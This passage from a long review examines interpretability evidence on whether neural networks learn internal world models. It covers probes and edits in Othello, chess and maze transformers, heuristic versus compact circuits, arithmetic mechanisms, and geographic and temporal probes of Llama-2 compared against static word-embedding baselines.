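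Milder opponents allow a comparison between random and human data. The table shows the share of games in which a network trained on ordinary next-token prediction made an illegal move.

| Training games | White moves at random | White plays the network's own favourite legal move |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95% | 42% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82% | 51% |
| 10 million random | 67% | 17% |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 11% | 29% |

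Here, whether random games teach the rules better depends on the opponent, although earlier Othello work had suggested that they do. Game length may explain part of the results in the first column, since a network that has learned to play well can checkmate a random opponent quickly and so has fewer chances to make a mistake.

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the networks used the board that a linear probe could decode. One attack always played the legal move that made the probe's decoded board least accurate. If the network's predictions depended on that board, this attack should have caused many illegal replies. It succeeded 54 per cent of the time against the network trained on ten million random games, less often than playing random moves did. They concluded that the decoded boards had no causal role in the predictions of most of their networks. Training a network to output the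 board as well as the next move barely helped against the strongest attack.

This result may differ from Karvonen's because the two studies examined different parts of the network. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in his smaller network, the success rate was 85.5 per cent at the fifth layer and 42.5 per cent at the eighth and last. Hazineh's group had found the same decline in Othello. If the last layer here also holds only a leftover copy of the board, the negative result is weaker evidence about the middle layers. The illegal moves are harder to dismiss, because they show that whatever these networks track is unreliable in unusual positions.

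*Chess-World-Model* (2026) includes such positions in a benchmark of ten million games, with a separate test set of random legal play. But it trains networks directly on the board state, so it measures how well different designs can track a board, not whether they learn to do so by predicting moves.

### Mazes

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave small transformers a list of a maze's connected neighbouring cells, in random order, followed by a start and a target. The network had to output the path between them. In the best network, linear probes could reconstruct the maze's walls with over 90 per cent accuracy from the activations at a single token, the one that marks the beginning of the path.

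Unlike an Othello move list, the input here spells out the whole maze, so this structure arguably isn't a *learned* world model under the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The probes show that the network gathers scattered facts about the maze into one place, but its paths weren't always consistent with those facts. On one common type of maze, 99.2 per cent of its paths reached the target, but only 84.0 per cent avoided going through walls.

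Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that the maze became easier to decode during the same periods of training in which performance improved most. They made no edits to test for a causal role, and called the finding "suggestive but incomplete evidence" of one. Some of their other networks performed well even though linear probes could not decode the maze from them.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) made the missing edits in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because a network may store more features than its vectors have dimensions, which is known as superposition. The autoencoder trains without labels, but Spies and colleagues used labels afterwards to find the features that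 matched connections in the maze.

One of the two main networks had a single feature for each connection. The other used a pair, one specific to the connection and one active for connections in general. The pair probably explains why earlier edits based on linear probes had failed in networks of this kind, because a probe gives a single direction and moving along it also disturbs the general feature.

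Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make the network draw a path through the new opening. Switching features off worked less well. In the network with paired features, additions succeeded in 35 per cent of cases. Removals never succeeded, because the tests used inputs with one more connection than that network had seen in training, and it couldn't solve such mazes even without any intervention. But it could sometimes use an extra connection when the researchers added it directly to the activations. This suggests that the network's difficulty was at least partly in processing the longer list of connections, and that the part that used the maze could handle more connections than the network's ordinary performance suggested.

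### Seven networks that agree

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, returned to Othello with different networks and a different measure. They trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello games, using versions with and without earlier training on text. When trained on the full synthetic set, all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With fewer games, the versions with earlier training on text often did worse. On the full championship set, for example, GPT-2's error rate was 13.6 per cent with text training and 5.6 per cent without it.

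They then claimed "considerably stronger evidence" for a world model than the earlier probing studies had offered, citing up to 99 per cent accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". Grounding usually means connecting symbols to the things they stand for, but this measure compares two networks with each other. Both receive the same games. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are their activations in the last layer, the supervised version finds the linear map $W$ that brings the first as close as possible to the second:

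$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert WF_1 - F_2 \rVert$$

The unsupervised version doesn't use information about which activations come from the same position. It trains a classifier to tell the two networks' activations apart, trains $W$ to increase the classifier's errors, and then refines the map. The score, which is calculated without the true board, is the average cosine similarity of the matched vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

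High agreement would be evidence that the networks represent the board internally only if networks without such a representation agreed less. Two networks could agree because both record the latest move, or how many moves the players have made. Cosine similarity can also be high because two vectors share one large entry. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second entries, yet their similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. Yuan and Søgaard report no score for untrained networks that would show how much of the agreement has such causes.

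The details weaken the claim further. In the study's table of similarities, the unsupervised scores run from 72.6 to 97.2 per cent, not 99. Bart and Mistral got the top score on synthetic games, but only 79.1 per cent in the supervised version, which is odd because that version had more information. The networks compared were also trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, 27 to 38 per cent of their moves were illegal, so whatever they had in common was not an accurate board. The study is good evidence that many kinds of network can learn to play legally, but its alignment scores add little to the case for an internal board.

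Agreement is more informative when the things being compared have a known meaning. *MetaOthello* compared probe directions, each of which represents the contents of one square. One network learned both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled square names. The directions for the two versions had a similarity of 0.03 at first and 0.98 after the best rotation. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same treatment, which shows how much similarity the alignment itself can create. The study also included versions with different rules, such as one that removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. In these games, probes from ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the board almost as well as the games' own probes.

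Researchers have decoded states in several domains, with both human and random data, and editing those states often has the expected effect. These replications make it unlikely that the first result was a quirk of Othello, but because they repeat the same tests, they can't reveal a weakness in those tests. In chess as in Othello, probes and edits don't show whether the network updates its board with general rules or with thousands of local ones.

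## Whether the network follows compact rules or many local heuristics

In Othello, placing a disc flips any unbroken run of opposing discs that lies in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. This one short rule works for every square, every position and any size of board. An internal world model is compact if the network produces it with a similarly short procedure that covers all cases, rather than with a great many rules that each cover a few.

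Editing the network's internal board can't show whether compact rules or many local heuristics produced it, because later layers would rely on the board just as much either way. Researchers have to look at the steps that produce the board.

### Rules in single neurons

In 2024 a group of students in a training programme under Nanda tried to work out how Othello-GPT computes the board. According to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, their best guess was that it uses "many independent decision rules that are localized to small parts of the board".

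Each layer of the network has 2,048 neurons. A neuron takes in the residual stream, produces a single activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that activation to the stream. The students treated a neuron as a detector that is on when its activation passes a threshold, and compared the positions in which it was on with the positions that contained some pattern of discs.

One neuron in the second layer activates when a player has just taken A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards recording B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is often correct, because a disc on A4 often traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. A neuron in the first layer suppresses the second-layer neuron if B4 does not appear before A4 in the move list. The rule covers only these squares, so the network would need another neuron for the same arrangement one row lower.

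The rule is sometimes wrong, so other rules have to outvote it. Suppose White has just played A4 in two different games. In the first, B4 and C4 were black and D4 was white, so both B4 and C4 flip. In the second, B4 was already white, so A4 traps nothing in this row (the move is legal because of another line) and C4 stays black. The table adds up the votes on C4. Only the first rule comes from the students' study; the other two rules and all the numbers are hypothetical.

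| Rule | Vote in first game | Vote in second game |
|---|---|---|
| White has just taken A4, with discs on B4 and C4 | +2 | +2 |
| Black placed the disc on C4 | −1 | −1 |
| White placed the disc on B4 | 0 | −2 |
| Total (positive means white) | +1 | −1 |

Both totals are correct, although none of the rules involves trapping. But if Black had placed the disc on B4 and White had flipped it later, the third rule would contribute nothing and the total would be +1, which is wrong unless another rule compensates. In the real network, the students saw the A4 rule misfire and later layers correct the result. They suggested that the network's rare illegal moves might come from positions where the heuristics fail, but did not test this.

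Their evidence is stronger for the second half of the computation, from the board to the legal moves. They found 610 neurons that each almost perfectly detected patterns making a particular move legal. Switching off such neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered that move's probability by an average of only 1.5 per cent and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. Switching them off in the last layer raised the move's probability by 15 per cent, so the neurons in that layer normally lower it.

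Two of the same researchers worked on a larger follow-up, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, which fitted a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network's accuracy remained high when well-described neurons were replaced with their trees' predictions, but dropped sharply when those neurons were removed.

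In a narrower test, the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made it legal, and in 9.4 per cent of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but the move usually kept at least a tenth of its probability without them, so something else must also support it. Most neurons in the layer also did not fit a tree well. The study cites other work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move, which trees of this kind would not capture.

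### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell draws a conclusion from the students' findings, in four steps.

1. The network's activations encode the board, and the network uses this encoding to predict moves.
2. Many local rules produce the encoding, not one procedure.
3. Such an encoding is neither abstract nor efficient to use. It fits one version of the game and would not adapt easily to, say, a 10-by-10 board.
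4. What the network has is therefore more like Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to match the planets' paths, than like an orrery.

Probes and edits have established that the network encodes and uses the board state. It is less certain that local rules alone produce this representation. The students worked out the A4 rule in detail and found that the network's representation of a square switched back and forth between layers, as one would expect if different rules were outweighing each other. They could not rule out a succinct algorithm working alongside the rules.

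The step from local rules to inefficiency is weaker, because producing an encoding is different from using it. A linear probe can read the network's encoding of the board, and adding one vector can change it, however the network computed it. This meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, which does not specify how the network must compute its activations, so a patchwork of local rules can still produce one.

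The 10-by-10 board is hard to use as a fair test of abstraction. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so it could not play there even if it had learned the general rule. Researchers would have to train it further and see how quickly it learned. *MetaOthello* offers a partial substitute, though all its boards are eight by eight. One of its networks learned both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled square names. The researchers fed this network an ordinary game and applied a single rotation to its activations. At every layer but the last, this was enough to make the network predict the right moves for the scrambled version, so the board it had learned did not depend on which token stood for which square.

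The same study trained a network on two games whose flipping rules differ slightly. The network used one internal representation of the board for both games, and a small circuit in its middle layers marked the squares where the two rules gave different results. The researchers could shift the network from one game's moves to the other's by steering that circuit. This shared representation is more abstract than Mitchell's description suggests. But the network had seen 20 million games of each kind, so the result doesn't show that it could adapt to a new game from few examples.

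The orrery is also an awkward ideal, because Mitchell's complaint about adaptability would apply to its fixed gears as well.

### A rule written out in pieces

A finite network has to implement any rule in pieces, and the pieces may look like heuristics. Textbook circuits for adding binary numbers are a good example. Let $g_j$ be true if both digits in column $j$ are 1, which produces a carry, and $p_k$ if at least one digit in column $k$ is 1, which passes a carry on. Counting columns from the right, the carry into column $i$ is

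$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\Big(g_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i} p_k\Big)$$

A column receives a carry when some earlier column produces one and every column in between passes it on. A fast addition circuit has a separate gate for each pair of columns, or 36 gates for eight-digit numbers. Someone who recorded what each gate responds to would get a list of 36 local rules and might never notice that the circuit adds.

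Othello patterns have the same form, an unbroken run of opposing discs with one of the player's own discs at the far end. Counting every starting square, direction and length gives 1,036 patterns on an eight-by-eight board and 2,256 on a 10-by-10 board. To handle the larger board, a network that stores the patterns separately must store more than a thousand new ones, while a program that contains the general rule needs only a change of board size.

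A long list of rules doesn't show that a network lacks an algorithm. In complexity theory, each circuit handles only one size of input, but theorists count a family of circuits as one algorithm if a short program can generate them all. The analogous question for a network is whether a short description generates its list. In the students' results, neurons devoted to single moves in the fifth to seventh layers detected 75.2 per cent of the patterns almost perfectly, and 90.6 per cent under looser criteria. That is close to the full list, but a network that had expanded the general rule into a list should detect all the patterns about equally well. The network probably learned most entries separately, from examples, and came close to the general rule because the examples obey it.

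Mitchell grants that people also mix heuristics with abstract models. In her view, limited memory, speed and energy push people towards abstraction, and a large network lacks that pressure. This fits Othello-GPT, whose 25 million parameters leave plenty of room for a thousand patterns. One way to test this, which the students also proposed, is to train networks of different sizes and see whether the small ones find more compact solutions.

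### What a fixed number of layers allows

Eight layers are too few to update the board one move at a time, and the network can't reuse the finished boards from earlier moves. If the board after move 20 is complete only at the sixth layer, the computation for move 21 can't use it until the seventh, by which point its own board should already be complete. The network therefore has to build each board from partial results, which can include rules that are probably right.

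Some tasks allow a neater way round this limit. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. Because shuffles combine into other shuffles, a network can merge neighbouring pairs in one layer, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on, so seven layers are enough for 128 shuffles. Some models learned a mechanism like this. Others first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then worked out the rest by merging. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step updating.

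The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Pure merging generally worked on longer sequences, but in both groups accuracy fell steeply beyond a cutoff close to the training length, so even pure merging, the tidier method, was not a rule that worked for sequences of any length.

Othello moves are less suited than shuffles to being merged into one summary. A shuffle rearranges items the same way whatever their current order, but the discs that an Othello move flips depend on the board, so a summary of ten moves would have to cover their effect on every possible position. A bag of heuristics may be close to the best that an eight-layer network can do.

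*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track shuffles of five objects over arbitrarily long inputs in a single pass, assuming that two classes of circuits are different, as theorists believe. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit in theory. In practice, when ten models reasoned through five documents that each described 1,000 room swaps, three models got all five documents right and five models got at most one right.

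### Arithmetic as a second case

Children learn a compact procedure for addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four pretrained language models, including Llama3-8B, and found heuristics instead. When the prompt is "226 − 68 =", one neuron activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the tokens that fit its pattern, and "158" gets the highest total.

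About 200 neurons per layer in the second half of Llama3-8B were enough to produce correct answers, and 91 per cent of those neurons fitted a type of heuristic that the researchers had defined. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems that type applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. When the model got a problem wrong, it had at least as many relevant heuristics as usual, but their combined effect in favour of the right answer was weaker.

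Nikankin and colleagues consider this more surprising than the Othello result, because no heuristic is likely to work for every sum. As a limitation, they note that these models read a number such as 226 as one token, so the models can't readily use the digit-by-digit method that people use. A model that reads single digits might work differently.

It is also debatable whether such heuristics are the opposite of an algorithm. Suppose one rule narrows the answer to numbers between 150 and 180, another to numbers ending in 8, and a third to numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only 158 satisfies all three. Computing with remainders is a standard, general method of arithmetic.

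*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a more unified mechanism. It represents numbers as points on a helix, a coil on which the height increases with the number while the angle repeats. On a coil that turns once every ten, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same direction as 72 degrees, the angle for 2, and 2 is the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12. Many neurons respond periodically, as this account predicts. A neuron that is active for every tenth number could count as a heuristic in one study and as part of a helix in the other. According to the helix study, this method may be one of several in use, and it has a smaller causal role in Llama3.1-8B than in other models.

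Quanta Magazine brought the "bag of heuristics" idea to a wider audience and applied it to today's generative AI in general. It compared researchers to the blind men and the elephant, saying they hoped to find a whole Othello board but found "a bit of snake here, a chunk of tree there." This misdescribes the evidence, because probes do recover the whole board, though the network computes and uses it through a patchwork of heuristics. An unfinished study of one small network and a study of short sums are also weak evidence for a claim about all language models.

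### Whether simpler means more reliable

Compactness matters mainly because a compact rule should keep working on unfamiliar inputs. A small experiment shows that simplicity is not a dependable guide to whether a network will do so. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers. All of them learned to sort perfectly, but depending on their random starting parameters, some used the attention in both layers and others only in the first. Only the networks that used both could sort longer lists. The simpler ones even failed on short lists of consecutive numbers, which are rare in random training data. When the task was to find the smallest number, the simpler solution generalised better. Simplicity here means using fewer parts, which is not quite the same as having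 a short description, but the result shows that networks with equal training scores can use different procedures.

A network trained on Sudoku combines both kinds of structure, storing the state of the puzzle compactly in terms of the game's rules and reading it with many local detectors. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on worked solutions until it completed 97.5 per cent of new grids correctly. Linear probes identified the digit in a given cell only 80 per cent of the time, but they detected perfectly whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box. These 243 facts determine which of the 729 combinations of cell and digit the rules still allow, provided the cell is empty. When the researchers edited the network's representation of the three facts relevant to the next move,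 its top prediction changed in 99 per cent of cases. In the last layer, they also found separate neurons that each detect when one particular cell has only one possible digit left.

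## Maps and timelines in language models, and what word statistics explain

A list of Othello moves doesn't include the colours of the discs, so a network that represents those colours must have computed them from the moves. But ordinary text contains a lot of indirect information about places and dates, such as which cities share a river or a football league. When a probe finds a map in a language model, the model may have built that map, or the probe may have assembled it from many such associations.

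### Reading coordinates from names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They collected six sets of 20,000 to 40,000 names each and fed the names to the models one at a time. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and trained a linear probe on it to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The table gives R-squared on names held out from training.

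| Names | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

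Larger models did better on every dataset, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the most serious objection to their own finding. A model might have one feature for "in France", another for "in Peru", and so on. A probe could multiply the French feature by 46 and the Peruvian one by −9, add up the results, and put every French town at latitude 46. It would score well, although nothing in the model would represent France as north of Peru. The probe would have learned the countries' positions from the coordinates in its own training data.

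To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country, state or century missing and checked where the probes placed the missing names. Their measure, proximity error, is the share of names that the probe places closer to a name's true location than it places that name. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out a country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43. Leaving out a century hardly changed it. The probes tended to place missing countries in the right direction from the centre of the map, but in the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has a geometry of its own, and conceded that a hierarchy of labels, with regions that cross borders, could also explain the results.

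The researchers also found single neurons that track location or date, which they called space neurons and time neurons. These are better evidence than a probe's score because nobody trained the neurons to predict coordinates. In the smallest model, one time neuron's activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When the researchers fixed that activation at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a work appeared.

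Switching off one of the space neurons worsened the model's predictions most in sentences about climate, where the next token was a temperature or a climate code. The model may have been using latitude to predict climate, as a person might use a map. But the neuron may also have been responding to climate vocabulary, which varies with latitude, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

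The claim became more modest between versions. The original abstract, which the blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces, concluded that models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The revised abstract says that they "possess basic ingredients of a world model". The revised paper also states that representations of space and time are not in themselves a dynamic causal model, and it only conjectures that such a model exists, so its claim corresponds to a map on Andreas's scale, not an orrery.

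### Maps from newspapers

Marcus had little doubt about the results in the first version, but he disputed the conclusion and pointed out that researchers had been extracting geography from text for years. Dallas and Austin often appear together in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes.

One of his examples was *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009), which tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". Louwerse and Zwaan took 50 large American cities and articles from three newspapers. They used latent semantic analysis to give each word a vector of 300 numbers, based on the paragraphs in which it appeared. They then arranged the cities on a plane so that cities with similar vectors were close together. The correlation between this arrangement and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall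 Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

These maps are crude, and they have no orientation. *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) points out that the text gives no way to distinguish a correct map from one with north and south reversed. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did not have this problem because their training data specified which way was north.

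Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) later used a similar probe in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from the activations of several small language models. For comparison, they used Word2Vec, a static word embedding that gives each word one fixed vector computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Word2Vec doesn't process context, so "May" has the same vector whether it is a month or a verb.

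A linear probe on Word2Vec had an average error 50 per cent lower than a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 56 per cent for BERT-large, the best language model, and only 36 per cent for GPT-2. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec beat all the language models. None of the models gave accurate locations, and average errors ranged from 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres.

Gurnee and Tegmark replied in their paper that most of this earlier work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They also noted that the largest model Liétard and colleagues tested had 345 million parameters, about a two-hundredth of the size of the largest Llama-2. These are fair points, and the jump in accuracy was real. But Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test static embeddings on the names in their own dataset, so their results could not show how much of the new map came from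 the model's processing.

Marcus also objected that the published map put dozens of American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. The computer scientist Ernest Davis added, in comments to Marcus, that the model treated longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees and failed to capture that the ends meet. Neither complaint is much evidence about the model, because both concern the probe's output. A linear probe trained to predict longitude as a single number will place locations along a line even if the model represents a globe.

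Davis made a better point when he suggested asking the model how far a misplaced city is from a correctly placed one. If the answer doesn't depend on the position that the probe reads, the model isn't using that position as a map. He was willing to bet "very long odds" that the model wasn't using it that way.

### The same probes on static embeddings

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made the missing comparison by keeping Gurnee and Tegmark's worldwide places and historical figures, their type of probe, and their split between training and test names, but replacing Llama-2's activations with static word vectors. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in longer names, such as "Lake of the Ozarks", which discarded even the word order.

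| Source of the vectors | Places, R-squared | Year of death, R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2, smallest to largest | 0.88–0.91 | 0.79–0.84 |

Some of the simplest word statistics therefore account for half or more of the variation in places' locations and roughly half of the variation in people's dates of death. To see what the probe could be detecting, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are most similar to those of places in a given direction. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", western ones to American universities, and southern ones to "dengue". Together, these associations indicate a place's location fairly well.

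Llama-2 still has a large lead over the static embeddings, and most of it must come from how the later layers process the name. Averaging the model's own input vectors over all the name's tokens gives an R-squared of only 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as the static embeddings. Part of the lead could arise because most names consist of several tokens, which the model has to combine.

Language models can work out which place or person a name refers to, whereas an average of word vectors can't tell one Springfield from another. Barenholtz tested how much this matters with Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Wikipedia2Vec computes each vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles linked with it. The table covers only the names that have such a vector.

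| Source of the vectors | Latitude / longitude, R-squared | Median error | Year of death, R-squared | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

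Once it is clear which place or person is meant, fixed associations do about as well as Llama-2 on dates and as Pythia, a smaller open model, on places. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison favours the article vectors in two ways. Each vector is already matched to the correct place or person, whereas the language model has to infer which one is meant from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the datasets too.

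R-squared also overstates how closely the article vectors match Pythia on places. Their typical error is twice Pythia's, so Pythia's map would usually be better for finding a city. R-squared depends heavily on the largest errors, so the article vectors presumably make fewer very large errors but many more moderate ones.

### Countries, centuries and blur

Barenholtz argues that most of Llama-2's remaining advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Barenholtz compares the models with a predictor that is given each place's true country and always predicts that country's average coordinates. Although this predictor has no information about where places are within a country, its R-squared is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the models. The equivalent predictor for centuries scores almost exactly 1. A high R-squared on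 these datasets therefore can't show that a model represents anything finer than countries and centuries.

To measure knowledge of locations within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and true coordinates, then correlated the remainders. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, the correlation was never above 0.12 for the models and word vectors in this test.

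These low numbers look like evidence that the models store labels instead of a map or timeline. But a blurred timeline would also produce low numbers, because errors of a century or more swamp the differences between people who died in the same century. It is possible to estimate how low they should be. Let $w$ be the share of the total variation that lies within groups, which is 0.004 for centuries and 0.04 for latitude within countries. If a probe reads a continuous scale, and its errors are about equally large everywhere and ignore the boundaries between groups, the correlation within groups should be about

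$$r = \sqrt{\frac{wR^2}{wR^2 + 1 - R^2}}$$

For Llama-2 and year of death, R-squared is 0.78, so $r$ should be about $\sqrt{0.0031/0.2231}$, or 0.12. The table compares such estimates with the correlations Barenholtz measured.

| Source of the vectors | Within centuries: expected | Measured | Latitude within countries: expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
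| Pythia | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

For dates, the measured correlations are almost exactly what a blurred timeline would give, so they are no evidence for century labels. For latitude, all three correlations are lower than a blurred map would give, which suggests that country labels account for part of the result. Llama-2's shortfall is proportionally the smallest. The estimate is rough, since errors are surely larger in some parts of the world than others.

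Llama-2 also appears to represent more geography within countries than the first probe found. Barenholtz removed from the model's activations everything that a country label could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. This probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably made little use of this information because predicting the right country improved its score much more. When Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, which means that much of this finer ordering cannot be linearly predicted from GloVe's vectors.

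Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States support the same conclusion, since country labels can't explain an R-squared of 0.80 to 0.86 within one country, though state labels could explain part of it. Running static embeddings on the American places, which Barenholtz did not do, would be an easy way to find out more.

The hardest test in the study left out a whole continent. Every kind of vector then did worse than guessing the average coordinates. Llama-2's R-squared was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark had seen better results when they left out one country, but the neighbouring countries, which share a lot of vocabulary with the missing one, were still in the training data. The language models did better when the study left out a block of death years, with an R-squared of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while all the static vectors scored below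 zero.

If latitude were a single consistent direction in the activations, a probe trained on four continents should find it and predict latitudes on the fifth. The probe's failure to do so is evidence against such a direction, but it is not conclusive, because a probe with thousands of weights can find some other combination of activations that fits the four continents well but doesn't predict latitude on the fifth.

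Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, including on new names, can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words, but does not conclude that language models lack world models. The largest model compared was the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and larger models may generalise better to a missing continent.

Researchers still draw stronger conclusions from decoding results. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) drew a line from early texts to late ones in the output of commercial embedding models and ordered other texts along it, including US State of the Union addresses. They count the result as another sign of grounded representations. Speeches from different years discuss different wars and opponents, so a static baseline would help here too.

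### Pain and emotion

The baseline also bears on claims about inner states, which are relevant to arguments about AI welfare. Tagliabue and colleagues reported in 2026 that a direction in the activations of 25 open models separates descriptions of pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", from other sentences. Barenholtz built the same kind of direction from averaged static vectors. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence ranks above a randomly chosen control sentence, so guessing would score 0.5. On the main set, static vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88, the language models 0.91 to 1.00, and the best keyword method 0.73. Static vectors were much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences, scoring 0.66 to 0.71, while the directions in the language models separated the two in every case.

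The emotion case is similar. Sofroniew and colleagues, also in 2026, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels a given emotion, without naming the emotion or using a synonym. They found directions for these emotions in the model's activations. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used stories that another model had written under the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. Static vectors picked the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of new stories, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. The ban on naming the emotion is a weaker control than it seems, because a story about desperation can still mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left.

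Both original studies also reported that these representations affect what the models do. A static embedding has no behaviour, so it can't reproduce or undermine that finding. Barenholtz places all causal evidence, including the edits to Othello-GPT's board representation, outside the scope of the baseline.

### Why word counts produce circles and maps

That static vectors contain so much geography calls for an explanation, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, provide one. They start from a score for how strongly two words are associated:

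$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are how often each occurs overall. The score is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, positive if more often, and negative if less. Methods like Word2Vec learn a vector for each word, such that multiplying the matching entries of two words' vectors and adding the results gives roughly their score.

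The theory's main assumption is that, for some families of words, a pair's score depends only on the distance between the things the two words name. January and March are two months apart, as are June and August, so the two pairs should have about the same score. Karkada and colleagues found that this is close to true in real text.

A simplified example with four months shows what follows. Suppose the score of a month with itself is 1, with a month three months away 0, and with the opposite month −1. These vectors reproduce every score:

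| Month | Vector |
|---|---|
| January | (1, 0) |
| April | (0, 1) |
| July | (−1, 0) |
| October | (0, −1) |

For January and July, the calculation is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1, and for January and April it is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The four points lie on a circle in calendar order. No one specified that the year is a cycle, or even that months have an order. The circle arises because October is as strongly associated with January as January is with April.

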